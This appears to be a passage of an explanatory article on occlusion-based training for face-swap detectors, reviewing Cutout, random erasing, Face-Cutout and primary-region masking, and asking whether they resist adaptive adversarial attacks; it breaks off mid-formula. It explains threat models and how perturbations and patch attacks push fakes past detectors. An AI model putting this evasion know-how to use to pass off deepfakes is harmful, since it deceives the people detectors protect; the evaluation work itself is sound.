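# Adaptive Attacks on Face-Swap Detectors That Rely on Occlusion

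## What is an occlusion-based defence, and what makes an attack adaptive?

A face swap is an image or video in which one person's face (the source) replaces that of another (the target), while the target's body and background stay. A face-swap detector is a classifier that gives an image a score for being fake and compares it with a threshold. An occlusion-based defence is any method that erases parts of the faces used to train the detector, hides parts of the image when the detector is in use (test time), or does both.

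Calling occlusion a "defence" slightly overstates its purpose, because erasing parts of training images began as a remedy for overfitting in ordinary image recognition, where nobody is trying to fool the classifier. Whether it also helps against an attacker who knows the detector was trained this way is a separate question. Such an attacker can alter a finished fake until the detector scores it as real. The attacker can also build a detector-guided generator by training the face-swap generator itself with an objective that rewards images the detector scores as real.

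### Making a face swap

*Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing methods into five families, from 3D face models to diffusion models. All of them aim to produce a face with the source's identity and the target's pose, expression and lighting. The original deepfake technique is the easiest to follow. One encoder network compresses a face into a short code, and two decoder networks learn to rebuild a face from that code, one for the source and one for the target. To make the swap, a user puts a frame of the target through the encoder and then through the source's decoder, which produces the source's face with the target's expression.

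Many methods then have to put this new inner face back into the frame. *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (2019) gives the blending step as

fake = A ⊙ face + (1 − A) ⊙ frame

where ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication and A is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where A is 1 the pixel comes from the generated face, where A is 0 it comes from the original frame, and near the edge the two mix. *GaussianSwap* (2026), a recent video method, uses the same formula but first trims and blurs the edge of the mask, because a sharp edge leaves visible artefacts. Outside the mask the frame is the original one. So whatever gives away a swap of this kind lies in the inner face or along the seam.

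### Training and scoring a detector

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Deepfakes*, describe the common pipeline: a face tracker finds the face in a video frame, and a neural network classifies the cropped face as real or fake, one frame at a time. (Some detectors take a short run of frames instead.) Developers train the network on labelled images, with c = 1 for a fake and c = 0 for a real one. If p is the score, the log loss on an image is

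−[c ln p + (1 − c) ln(1 − p)]

which is near zero for a confident right answer and grows without limit for a confident wrong one. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average.

Suppose a detector gives four fakes the scores 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and four real images 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Its average log loss is 0.36, compared with 0.69 for a detector that always answers 0.5. AUC is the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random real image, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The fake scores higher in 15 of the 16 fake–real pairs here, all except 0.30 against 0.40, so the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches three of the four fakes and passes every real image.

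Now an attacker alters the fakes, and their scores fall to 0.70, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.15. The attack success rate is the share of fakes caught before the attack that pass as real after it. Two of the three fakes caught earlier now score below the threshold, so the rate is 67%. The fake that scored 0.30 before the attack does not count because it had already passed. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, define the measure this way to separate the attacker's successes from the detector's ordinary mistakes. AUC has dropped only to 13/16, or about 0.81, because it does not depend on the threshold. A detector can therefore keep a respectable AUC under an attack that works most of the time, so it matters which of the two numbers a researcher reports.

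### Cutout and random erasing

Two research teams published the basic erasing methods within days of each other in August 2017. Both methods fit one formula. Let M be a mask of ones with a block of zeros in it. The training image x becomes

x' = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ fill

which is the blending formula again, with a blank in place of the new face.

Cutout places a square of fixed size at a random position in the image and fills it with zeros. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, let the square extend past the border of the image. They found this critical to good performance, probably because the network then gets some examples with most of the picture visible. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32-pixel pictures in ten classes, they chose a 16×16 square, which is a quarter of the image. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred finer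 classes, 8×8 was best. On 96×96 pictures they used squares of 24 or 32 pixels a side. Accuracy rose with the size of the square up to a point, then fell below that of a network trained without cutout. DeVries and Taylor suggest that finer distinctions depend more on small details and that the surroundings help less with them. If they are right, cutout may need particular care in face-swap detection, since the traces of a swap can be very small.

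Random erasing varies the size and shape of the erased block. In *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017), each training image has a 50% chance of having a rectangle replaced with random pixel values. The rectangle covers 2% to 40% of the image and has an aspect ratio between 0.3 and 3.33. This method cut one network's error on CIFAR-10 from 5.17% to 4.31%, while a black fill cut it only to 4.62%. Keeping the erased area in one piece seems to matter more than the choice of fill. When Zhong and colleagues randomised roughly as many pixels but scattered them over the image, the error rose to 6.52%.

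Neither team worked on fakes, where erasing part of an image can make its label wrong. A photo of a cat with half the cat erased still shows a cat, but a swapped frame with its whole inner face erased is still labelled fake even though nothing fake remains. Face-Cutout, a later variant for deepfake detectors, uses facial landmarks to decide where to erase.

Both original methods act only during training. When the network classifies a new image, M is 1 everywhere and the network receives the full picture, including every pixel an attacker has changed, so any protection has to come from what the network learned. If the defender hides parts of the image at test time, the network does not receive the pixels where M is 0, including any the attacker changed. But M also removes evidence of the forgery, and the attacker may know how the defender chooses M.

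### Three meanings of robustness

Researchers call a detector robust on the strength of quite different tests.

Zhong and colleagues tested resistance to occlusion by hiding random regions of the CIFAR-10 test pictures. With half of each picture hidden, the network trained with random erasing got 56.36% wrong, against 75.04% for the ordinary network. Random erasing helped, but the network still misclassified more than half the pictures. A detector that does well on a test like this should cope better with sunglasses, hands and microphones.

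Another test uses forgery methods that were absent from the training data. In a classic result, *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* reports that a leading detector of the time had an AUC above 99% on the manipulation it was trained on, but a much lower AUC on others. This gap has since narrowed, but it remains. *Can a World Model Predict a Deepfake Video?* (2026) reports a detector with an average AUC of 95.5% on eight unseen face-swap generators and between 87% and 91% on four established outside datasets. On a more recent dataset, its AUC was only 66.4%, which was still higher than that of the two other detectors compared.

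Detectors also face deliberate attacks. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes an experiment by Nicholas Carlini and Hany Farid on a detector of AI-generated images with an AUC of 0.95. They used a substitute classifier to work out tiny changes to the images, without access to the detector itself. These changes lowered the AUC to 0.22, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which means the detector usually rated fakes as more likely to be real than real images.

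A good result on one of these tests is no evidence of a good result on another, because the tests measure different quantities. Tests with covered faces or new generators measure the average loss over randomly placed squares, or over forgeries made without this detector in mind. An attacker looks for the permitted change δ that makes the loss on x + δ as large as possible. A network can have a low average loss and still have a very high loss at some point very close to almost every image. Erasing also destroys only one region, whereas a dense perturbation shifts every pixel by no more than a small cap called epsilon. Training with missing regions has no obvious bearing on robustness to dense perturbations. It could more plausibly help against a patch attack, which changes one small region by any amount, but the random squares used in training are not the ones an attacker would choose.

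### What the attacker knows

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one built after the defender has settled every detail of the defence. The attacker uses knowledge of that defence and is limited only by the threat model, meaning the stated rules on what the attacker knows and may change.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the detector. A white-box attacker has its parameters and so can compute its gradients, which measure how the score would respond to a change in each pixel. If the detector makes random choices at test time, Athalye and colleagues allow the attacker to know the distribution of those choices but not the particular draw. The attacker can then optimise against the average over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters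 but may know the architecture or the training data, and can use either to train a surrogate detector, attack that, and hope that the altered fake also passes the real one. How close the surrogate has to be must be found by experiment, and *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tests attackers whose model or dataset differs from the defender's. The black-box attacker of Hussain and colleagues knows the layout of the pipeline and the face tracker, but otherwise can only submit frames and read the scores. The least informed attacker cannot see even the scores. Athalye and colleagues doubt that defenders should assume an attacker knows so little, and think a convincing threat model grants at least the architecture, the training algorithm and permission to submit queries.

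An attack is adaptive if it is designed with the defence in mind, and white-box if the attacker has the detector's parameters. People often confuse the two. An attacker without any parameters can still be adaptive if they know that the detector hides random parts of each image and plan for it. A stock attack that ignores the defence is not adaptive, even if the attacker has every parameter.

### The case for adaptive tests

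The case for adaptive attacks rests on the poor record of earlier defences. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. Most attacks use the gradient to change an input step by step until the model gives a wrong answer. A defence can make the gradient useless by adding randomness or an operation with no usable derivative. The attack then fails, even though equally small changes to the input would still produce a wrong answer. By working around the obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other in part. They also note that an attacker needs to find only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none exists.

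Defenders responded by running their own adaptive attacks, but this was not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen newer defences, almost all of which came with an adaptive evaluation, and got past every one. A typical case is Mixup Inference, which blends the input with other pictures and averages the network's outputs. Under its designers' adaptive attack, the defended network kept about 57% accuracy, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the defence. When Tramèr and colleagues properly included the blending step in their attack, accuracy fell to 43.9%, so nearly all of the apparent benefit had come from a weak test. They had suspected this because the designers' adaptive attack did little better than one that ignored the defence.

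In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a defence that gives each class a dummy twin. Training steers attacked images into the twin, which the system then reads as the correct class. AutoAttack, the standard battery of attacks, is designed only to push an image out of its true class, so it tends to push the image into the twin. The defence kept 58.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but only 29.52% under an attack that steers images away from both the class and its twin.

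An adaptive attack's result deserves the same checking as the claim it overturns, because attackers make mistakes too. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) cut a randomised defence's accuracy from 62% to 11%, but a first version of their report had a bug that let the attack's changes grow to ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug.

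Not every defence fails against adaptive attacks. Athalye and colleagues could not undercut the claims for adversarial training, in which developers train the network on attacked images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts it among the few approaches that hold up, although it reduces accuracy on ordinary images and gives little protection against kinds of attack outside the training. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that one defence against patch attacks, PAD, stayed robust under adaptive attack, while another, SAC, failed easily. The proposed explanation is that PAD's large model makes gradients hard to optimise. That is not very reassuring, because many defences of 2018 owed their apparent strength to the same difficulty.

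Most of this evidence comes from small pictures of animals and vehicles, so applying it to face-swap detectors relies partly on analogy. The analogy seems fair, since the detectors are the same kind of network and an attacker has only one boundary to cross, from fake to real. But direct tests are scarce, and some detector papers do not attempt them. *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (2026), which proposes a detector of AI-generated images, claims robustness only to common image degradations, image reconstruction, and attacks transferred from other models. It does not cover white-box attacks or attacks fully adapted to the detector.

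## Does training on partly erased faces improve face-swap detection?

Training on partly erased faces usually improves detection, but by less than the headline figures suggest. It tends to help when the test fakes come from the same dataset as the training fakes, although random erasing made detection worse on one dataset. In the most direct comparison on datasets the detector had never seen, erasing random rectangles added a point or two of AUC on average, while erasing the areas that detectors depend on most added about six. All these tests used ordinary fakes, not ones made to evade the detector.

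### Why detectors memorise faces

Datasets for training detectors encourage overfitting because they show the same people repeatedly. Das, Seferbekov and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Solving the DeepFake Problem*, counted the faces in three widely used datasets. DFDC, from Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, has about 119,000 videos but only 960 actors, so the average actor appears in more than 120 videos. Celeb-DF has 590 real videos of 59 celebrities and 5,639 face swaps. FaceForensics++ has 1,000 real videos, nearly all of different people, and 4,000 fakes made from them with four methods. Two of the methods swap faces, while Face2Face transfers expressions and NeuralTextures mainly changes the mouth.

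A network can lower its training loss on such data by memorizing which faces are usually labeled "fake", without learning what a forgery looks like. An ordinary random split of the videos hides the problem because the same people appear in the test set, where memorization still works. Das and colleagues therefore grouped the videos by face and kept each group on one side of the split.

Erasing should help because it makes the person harder to recognise, and a different part is erased each time the face appears in training. But random erasing can also remove everything fake from an image that is still labelled "fake". The loss on that image is still −ln p, which pushes the score p towards 1, and the network can reach a high score only by using something else in the picture, such as the person's identity. Erasing would then encourage the reliance on identity that it was meant to reduce.

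### How Face-Cutout chooses what to erase

Das and colleagues designed Face-Cutout to avoid this. One of them, Selim Seferbekov, had won the DFDC competition with a detector that also trained on faces with parts erased. Face-Cutout first marks 68 landmarks around the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw, then joins some of them into polygons to define areas that may be erased. Some polygons outline a single feature, such as the mouth, while others are convex hulls, the smallest outlines without dents that enclose a random selection of the landmarks.

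The method also needs to know where the forgery is. It compares each fake frame with the real frame from which the fake was made, using structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images are in each small area. The result is a difference mask with a 1 for each forged pixel and a 0 for each unchanged one. If A is the set of all forged pixels and Co the set of forged pixels inside a candidate polygon, then

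ρ = |Co| / |A|

is the share of the forgery that the cut would remove. Face-Cutout accepts the polygon only if ρ is at most 0.3. Within that limit it prefers large polygons, so as to remove as much irrelevant material as possible.

Suppose a fake has 10,000 forged pixels. One candidate cut runs along the jaw and cheek and covers 6,000 pixels, of which 2,400 are forged. Here ρ is 0.24, so the method accepts the cut and leaves 7,600 forged pixels for the network to find. Another candidate covers only 4,000 pixels, around the eyes and nose, but all of them are forged, so ρ is 0.40 and the method rejects it because it would remove too much of the evidence.

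Real images have no forged pixels, so the rule cannot apply to them and they get whatever polygon the method proposes. If this makes large holes in the middle of the face more common on real images, the network could learn to use the holes as a shortcut for predicting the label. Computing the difference mask also requires the original of every fake. Research datasets include these originals, but fakes collected from the internet usually come without them.

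### Results on familiar data

Das and colleagues trained two standard image-classification networks, EfficientNet-B4 and Xception, on each dataset. The table gives the log loss (lower is better) on test images from the same dataset, with the AUC in brackets as a percentage.

| Network and dataset | No erasing | Random erasing | Face-Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4, DFDC | 0.397 (87.1) | 0.318 (91.0) | 0.257 (92.7) |
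| EfficientNet-B4, FaceForensics++ | 0.215 (95.6) | 0.239 (95.0) | 0.178 (98.8) |
| EfficientNet-B4, Celeb-DF | 0.104 (98.8) | 0.048 (99.5) | 0.065 (99.2) |
| Xception, DFDC | 0.560 (78.6) | 0.501 (82.1) | 0.472 (82.0) |
| Xception, FaceForensics++ | 0.247 (89.9) | 0.287 (88.4) | 0.195 (96.7) |
| Xception, Celeb-DF | 0.199 (98.2) | 0.098 (99.2) | 0.096 (99.4) |

Face-Cutout beat the plain network every time. Random erasing made both networks worse on FaceForensics++, but on Celeb-DF it gave EfficientNet-B4 its lowest loss and brought Xception almost level with Face-Cutout.

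The deleted-forgery explanation fits this pattern fairly well. FaceForensics++ includes NeuralTextures fakes, where one rectangle over the mouth can remove most of the evidence, while Celeb-DF consists of full face swaps, which a rectangle is less likely to cover completely. A rival explanation is that FaceForensics++ has hardly any repeated faces, so there is less memorising for erasing to prevent. That cannot fully explain the pattern, because Face-Cutout helped on FaceForensics++ too. Das and colleagues also varied the limit on ρ for EfficientNet-B4 on DFDC. As they let the cuts remove more of the forgery, the loss rose until the results were almost the same as with random erasing.

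Varying which part of the face is erased also helps. When the same feature was always erased in training on DFDC, EfficientNet-B4's loss was between 0.310 and 0.320, hardly better than with random erasing. Choosing randomly among the eyes, nose and mouth lowered the loss to 0.280, and adding the convex hulls lowered it to the 0.257 in the table. Black and random fills gave similar losses (0.257 and 0.255), but white was clearly worse at 0.311.

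The table does not fully support the abstract's claim that Face-Cutout reduces log loss by 15.2% to 35.3% "compared to other occlusion-based techniques". The reductions in the table roughly match that range only in comparison with the network trained without erasing, such as the 35% reduction for EfficientNet-B4 on DFDC. Compared with random erasing, the only other occlusion method in the table, Face-Cutout's effect on log loss ranges from a 32% reduction for Xception on FaceForensics++ to a 35% increase for EfficientNet-B4 on Celeb-DF.

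The methods ranked in the opposite order in another experiment. Khan and Dang-Nguyen (2022), in *Hybrid Transformer Network for Deepfake Detection*, trained a larger detector on FaceForensics++. It classified 97.00% of test videos correctly when trained with two random squares erased, 95.57% with facial features erased and 92.71% with no augmentation. Their facial cuts follow landmarks but have no limit like ρ, so they can remove a whole forged mouth. This suggests that Face-Cutout benefits more from limiting lost evidence than from following landmarks. However, the two erasing methods differed by only ten of the 700 test videos. The gain over no augmentation is also not due to erasing alone, because both erasing models were trained on rotated, shifted and rescaled faces too.

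Combining facial-feature erasing with ordinary cutout may not help either. Zhu, Nan and Lian (2024), in *Data-Driven Deepfake Image Detection Method*, describe a competition entry that already erased facial features. Adding ordinary cutout lowered its score from 0.9692 to 0.9679.

A more serious limit on the Face-Cutout results is that the training and test fakes came from the same datasets. Das and colleagues improved on common practice by keeping the same faces out of both sets, but the test fakes still shared their forgery methods, cameras and compression with the training fakes. They also trained and tested on a mixture of all three datasets, where Face-Cutout cut EfficientNet-B4's loss by 11% compared with random erasing. Since that test also used the same datasets for training and testing, these experiments provide no evidence about unseen kinds of forgery.

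### Erasing what the detector relies on

Face-Cutout avoids erasing the forged pixels. Another family of methods deliberately erases the strongest evidence of forgery, on the theory that this forces the detector to learn other cues.

Wang and Deng (2021), in *Representative Forgery Mining for Fake Face Detection*, noticed that ordinary detectors respond to a small part of the face. Their method measures this during training. The network gives each image two raw outputs, O_fake and O_real, and the sensitivity of a pixel is

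s = max |∂O_fake/∂x − ∂O_real/∂x|

where x is the pixel's value and the maximum is over its three colour channels. A high value means that a small change to the pixel would shift the verdict a lot. A white-box attacker would use much the same gradient to decide which pixels to alter, but here the developer uses it to decide which pixels to hide. The method ranks the pixels, places a block of random values over the most sensitive one, then moves to the most sensitive pixel still visible, until it has placed three blocks. Each block can be up to 120 pixels a side on a 224-pixel image, so the blocks can hide much of the face. The network then trains on what remains.

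Wang and Deng tested this on DFFD, a collection of about 59,000 real and 240,000 fake faces that includes swaps, edited faces and entirely generated ones. Plain Xception already had an AUC of 99.94%, which left little room to show improvement, so they measured the share of fakes caught when the threshold allowed only one false alarm per 10,000 real images. Plain Xception caught 87.2%, erasing a single random block in training raised this to 92.6%, and the full method reached 95.5%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from erasing one random block, and the rest from choosing where to erase and using several blocks.

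Erasing the wrong part of the face can also reduce detection. On Celeb-DF, with one false alarm per 1,000 real images, the plain network caught 89.1% of fakes and Wang and Deng's method caught 93.9%. Random erasing caught 88.1%. Adversarial erasing, an older method that chooses what to erase using a coarse map from the network's last layer, caught 84.1%. The best block size also varied. On one small subset of Celeb-DF, the large blocks lowered detection and blocks of at most 30 pixels raised it, while on another subset the large blocks did much better. A developer therefore has to tune the method to the data, which is a problem when the detector needs to catch fakes nobody has seen yet.

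Wang and Deng's most informative experiment tested whether training on erased faces had taught the network to use more of the face. They replaced one region of each fake with the same region of a real face, which removed the forgery there. On Celeb-DF fakes with the eyes replaced, plain Xception's AUC fell to 70.0%, compared with 93.4% for the network trained on erased faces. With the nose replaced, the figures were 82.8% and 98.9%, and with the mouth replaced, 98.3% and 98.5%. The plain network evidently relied heavily on the eyes, and training on erased faces reduced that reliance.

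Even so, this training did not make the detector reliable on these images. At one false alarm per 1,000, the improved network caught 20.5% of the fakes with restored eyes, compared with 0.8% for the plain network. Fakes with little forged area remain hard for newer detectors as well. *RLDF* (2026) reports that most of the detectors it compares have a lower AUC on eye-only manipulations than on manipulations of any other region.

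### Results on unseen datasets

*Towards Generalizable Deepfake Detection by Primary Region Regularization* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) provides the best test of whether any of this carries over to new data. It starts from the same observation as Wang and Deng. A detector trained on one kind of face swap had an AUC of 99.82% on that kind and focused mainly on the nose, but it did badly on NeuralTextures fakes, where the evidence is around the lips. In the detectors examined, the "primary regions" that affect the verdict cover only about 11% to 21% of the image.

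Their method, primary region regularisation, finds these regions before the main training begins. Three finished detectors of different designs each produce a heat map of the areas behind their verdicts, and the method merges the three maps into one. If ℓ is the log loss and M is a mask with zeros over the primary region, the aim is to keep

ℓ(x) + ℓ(M ⊙ x)

low on average. The network has to classify the whole image correctly, and also the image without its most useful part. In practice, each training image has an even chance of losing part of its primary region, and the share it loses is random. The variation is important. When Cheng and colleagues used the same mask every time, the AUC of one network on one of the test sets fell from 70.5% to 63.3%.

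They trained five networks on FaceForensics++ (with a fifth forgery method added) and tested them on DFDC, Celeb-DF and DF-1.0, a dataset of fakes with deliberate distortions. They also trained the same networks with random rectangles and with randomly chosen facial features erased. Averaging their published AUCs over the three test sets gives these percentages:

| Network | No erasing | Random rectangles | Facial features | Primary regions |
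|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 58.6 | 63.4 | 63.4 | 67.3 |
| EfficientNet | 62.9 | 64.3 | 67.7 | 71.7 |
| VGG | 63.7 | 63.2 | 64.6 | 66.7 |
| F3-Net | 63.8 | 66.7 | 66.8 | 70.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |
| Average | 62.3 | 64.0 | 64.9 | 68.5 |

Erasing random rectangles raised the AUC in 11 of the 15 combinations of network and test set, and lowered it in four. The average gain was 1.7 points, but much of that came from F3-Net's 12-point jump on DF-1.0, and the median gain was 0.6 points. Cheng and colleagues give one figure per combination and don't report how much results varied between training runs, so a gain that small may be noise. The 6.1-point gain from erasing primary regions is more convincing because it appears for every network, including the two that weren't used to make the heat maps.

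Cheng and colleagues suggest that random rectangles do poorly because they often miss the face, whereas Wang and Deng object that random erasing favours the centre of the image. Both criticisms concern where the rectangle falls, and both may be right, depending on how tightly a developer crops the face.

The comparison also includes Wang and Deng's method, with Xception as the network. Its AUC was 66.0% on DFDC, 60.3% on DF-1.0 and 65.8% on Celeb-DF, averaging 64.0%. That is more than five points better than plain Xception, but less than one point better than random rectangles. The small lead over random rectangles may be partly because the method needs tuning, and researchers seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. Its AUC was 99.94% when it was trained and tested on Celeb-DF, so a score on familiar data is a poor guide to performance on other data.

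Fei, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mask*, found a much smaller advantage for well-chosen masks. They hid parts of the network's internal features instead of pixels. A "teacher" network ranked areas by how much they affected its prediction, and a "student" network trained with the most important quarter removed. After training on one kind of face swap from FaceForensics++, the student had an AUC of 81.4% on Celeb-DF. Removing a random quarter gave 81.0%, and removing the least important quarter gave 77.5%. On familiar FaceForensics++ data the order was reversed, with 98.6% for the most important quarter, 99.0% for a random one and 99.1% for the least important. If this pattern holds more widely, a test on familiar data can favour the method that does worst on new fakes.

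Fei and colleagues report an improvement of 16 points over plain Xception on Celeb-DF, but this does not measure the effect of masking alone. The Xception result came from earlier work that used different training data, and the new method also blends features from different training images. Their comparison of masks does not include an unmasked version.

### How large is the gain?

Results for plain Xception show why figures from different papers should not be compared directly. For Xception trained on FaceForensics++ and tested on Celeb-DF, Cheng and colleagues report an AUC of 56.8%, Fei and colleagues report 65.3%, and *Exploring Unbiased Deepfake Detection via Token-Level Shuffling and Mixing* (2025) reports 73.7%. Differences in cropping, compression and training can easily produce this spread, which is almost three times the average gain from erasing primary regions. The 73.7% for plain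 Xception is also well above the 65.9% that Cheng and colleagues obtained for Xception after erasing its primary regions. Erasing can improve a given detector, but it may matter less than the rest of how the detector is trained.

The same 2025 work proposes an alternative to erasing. Its detector divides the image into patches, which it represents internally as "tokens". During training, it shuffles the tokens and replaces some with tokens from other images, so that it cannot use a clue's position or the background as a shortcut. Adding these two steps raised the detector's AUC from 90.7% to 93.1% on Celeb-DF and from 78.3% to 81.2% on DFDC. These gains are smaller than those from erasing primary regions, but this detector was far stronger to begin with and had fewer easy mistakes left to correct.

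Other recent evidence is less encouraging but also less direct. *Seeing What Matters* (2025) tested CutMix, which fills the missing rectangle with a piece of another image, on detectors of AI-generated video. Together with MixUp, which blends whole images, it improved detection very little, if at all, while adding fakes made by reconstructing real videos improved it significantly. The detector in *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes* (2026), which analyzes video with sound, depends for much of its performance on artificial forgeries that its developers make by blending. Without the visual ones, its average score fell from 94.9 to 81.2. Neither experiment tests erasing by itself on face swaps, but they suggest that a developer with limited time may gain more from new kinds of training fakes than from hiding parts of existing ones.

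### Faces that are already covered

Training on faces with missing regions might prepare a detector for faces behind masks, hands or captions. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Deepfake Detection for Facial Images with Facemasks* by digitally adding facemasks to real and fake images. They compared ordinary training with two ways of handling the masks. The first continued the training on faces with black patches over the nose and mouth. The second removed everything below the eyes in both training and testing, so the detector never received the mask.

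Here are Xception's AUCs, in per cent, on the two face-swap methods in FaceForensics++:

| Training and test images | Deepfakes | FaceSwap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no facemask | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| Ordinary training, facemask | 80.3 | 83.6 |
| Black patches in training, facemask | 83.1 | 81.7 |
| Upper face only, facemask removed by cropping | 96.6 | 91.2 |

Black patches recovered only a little of the lost performance on one method and slightly reduced performance on the other. Cropping recovered nearly all of the loss on Deepfakes and more than half on FaceSwap. The upper face therefore still held plenty of evidence, but a detector with ordinary training could not use it well when a facemask was in view. Patches probably helped so little because a facemask, besides hiding pixels, adds edges, folds and colours that a black patch does not have, and these can mislead a network that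 has never seen them. A developer can crop out a covering if they know what it will be, but not if it could be anywhere on the face.

These tests may also be harder than real cases in one respect. Ko and colleagues added the facemask after the forgery, so it hid evidence of the swap without creating any. When the person in the original video is already wearing something over the face, the swap has to be generated around it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* that generators often produce blurred eyes or distorted outlines near such obstructions, which could help a detector.

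On social media, though, much of what covers a face is added after the forgery, such as watermarks, subtitles, scrolling comments and stickers. Yang and colleagues built a dataset that includes these, and report that detectors with 99% accuracy on FaceForensics++ fall to 68.2% on real-world deepfakes. That drop also reflects newer forgery methods, so it does not measure the effect of covering alone. Covered faces are a problem even for detectors that also use sound. *Leave No Stone Unturned* (2026) presents a detector that checks whether face and voice match, and lists masked faces among the detector's main failures because too little of the face is visible to compare with the speech.

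## Does that training also make the detector harder to fool on purpose?

Training on partly erased faces may help a detector resist patch attacks, but probably not dense perturbations. Most of the evidence is indirect because it comes from classifiers of ordinary pictures.

### One feature or four

A simple example shows the difference. Suppose a detector measures four features, at the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. Each runs from −1 (looks real) to 1 (looks fake), and a covered feature counts as 0. The detector calls an image fake if its score, a weighted sum of the four features, is above 0. Detector A gives the eyes a weight of 1 and ignores everything else, while detector B gives each feature a weight of 1/4. Now suppose all four features equal 1 on a particular fake, so each is equally strong evidence.

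| Change to the fake | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Eyes covered | 0 | 0.75 |
| Every feature lowered by 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Eyes alone lowered by 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Eyes alone pushed to −1 | −1 | 0.5 |

Covering the eyes removes A's whole score but only a quarter of B's. Training with erasing therefore favours B, because A has a high loss whenever the eyes are erased. But a dense perturbation that lowers every feature by ε lowers both scores by ε, since B's falls by 4 × ε/4, so B is no harder to fool this way than A. A patch attack on the eyes lowers B's score by only a quarter as much as A's. Such a patch can do more damage than a cover, because it can add evidence of a real face as well as remove evidence of a fake one, but even the strongest possible patch on one feature leaves B's score at 0.5.

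The same holds for any weights w₁ to w₄. The most that a change of up to ε per feature can shift the score is

ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃| + |w₄|)

and the most that a change of size d to a single feature can shift it is d times the largest |w|. Spreading the weight out lowers the largest weight but leaves the sum at 1.

Tests with random damage make B look better than it is. If each feature picks up independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, A's score varies by 0.1 and B's by only 0.05, because the four errors partly cancel. An attacker pushes all four features in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel.

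Real networks are not linear, so these results are only predictions. A patch in one corner may change how a network processes the rest of the face, in which case its effect on the output is far out of proportion to its area. The sum of a real network's weights is not fixed either, so training on erased faces could also raise or lower the sensitivity to dense changes. Wang and Deng's experiment with restored eyes supports the prediction about covering, since the detector trained on erased faces lost much less AUC than the plain one. But they took the eyes from real faces and did not optimise them to fool either detector.

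### Covered pictures and attacked pictures

In *CutMix*, Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) tested the same networks on covered pictures and on attacked ones. They trained ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. Cutout blanked a square half as wide as the picture. Mixup and CutMix combine two pictures and blend their labels, so a picture that is 60% dog and 40% cat is labelled 0.6 dog and 0.4 cat.

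The attack was white-box and changed each picture in a single step. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each network classified correctly.

| Training | Ordinary pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No extra augmentation | 76.3 | 8.2 |
| Cutout | 77.1 | 11.5 |
| Mixup | 77.4 | 24.4 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 31.0 |

Cutout clearly helped on covered pictures, both when a blank hole hid the centre and when only the centre was visible. Under attack, it raised accuracy by 3.3 points, but the network still misclassified nearly nine in ten pictures. Mixup helped only marginally on covered pictures, but its accuracy under attack was more than twice cutout's. So success on covered pictures was a poor guide to success against this attacker, much as the linear example predicts for dense perturbations.

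CutMix's 31.0% looks like a real defence, but a one-step attack is a weak test. It computes the gradient of the loss ℓ once and then changes the picture by

δ = ε × sign(∇ℓ)

which moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss at the starting point. Against detectors A and B this is the best dense attack there is, because the slope of a linear detector is the same everywhere. The loss of a real network curves, so a direction that raises the loss at first may soon stop raising it or even lower it. A multi-step attack takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. A network can therefore do well against one step simply because its gradient at the original picture points the wrong way, while a harmful change of the same size still exists.

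Accuracy can be much lower under stronger attacks. In *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline*, Liu (2023) attacked one network in several ways, with the same limit on how much each picture could be changed. The network classified 60.44% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly under a one-step attack, 48.74% under a ten-step attack, and 45.19% under AutoAttack. Unlike Yun and colleagues' networks, it had been trained on attacked pictures. Without such training, accuracy under a strong multi-step attack usually falls close to zero, and CutMix's 31.0% would probably fall most of the way there too.

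Networks can learn to resist the one-step attack specifically. Liu describes a failure called catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against one-step attacks suddenly becomes vulnerable to multi-step ones.

### Erasing combined with adversarial training

If erasing gives little protection alone, it might still strengthen a defence that works. Adversarial training is the obvious candidate. In this kind of training the developer looks for the network parameters θ that minimise

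Σ max ℓ(x + δ; θ)

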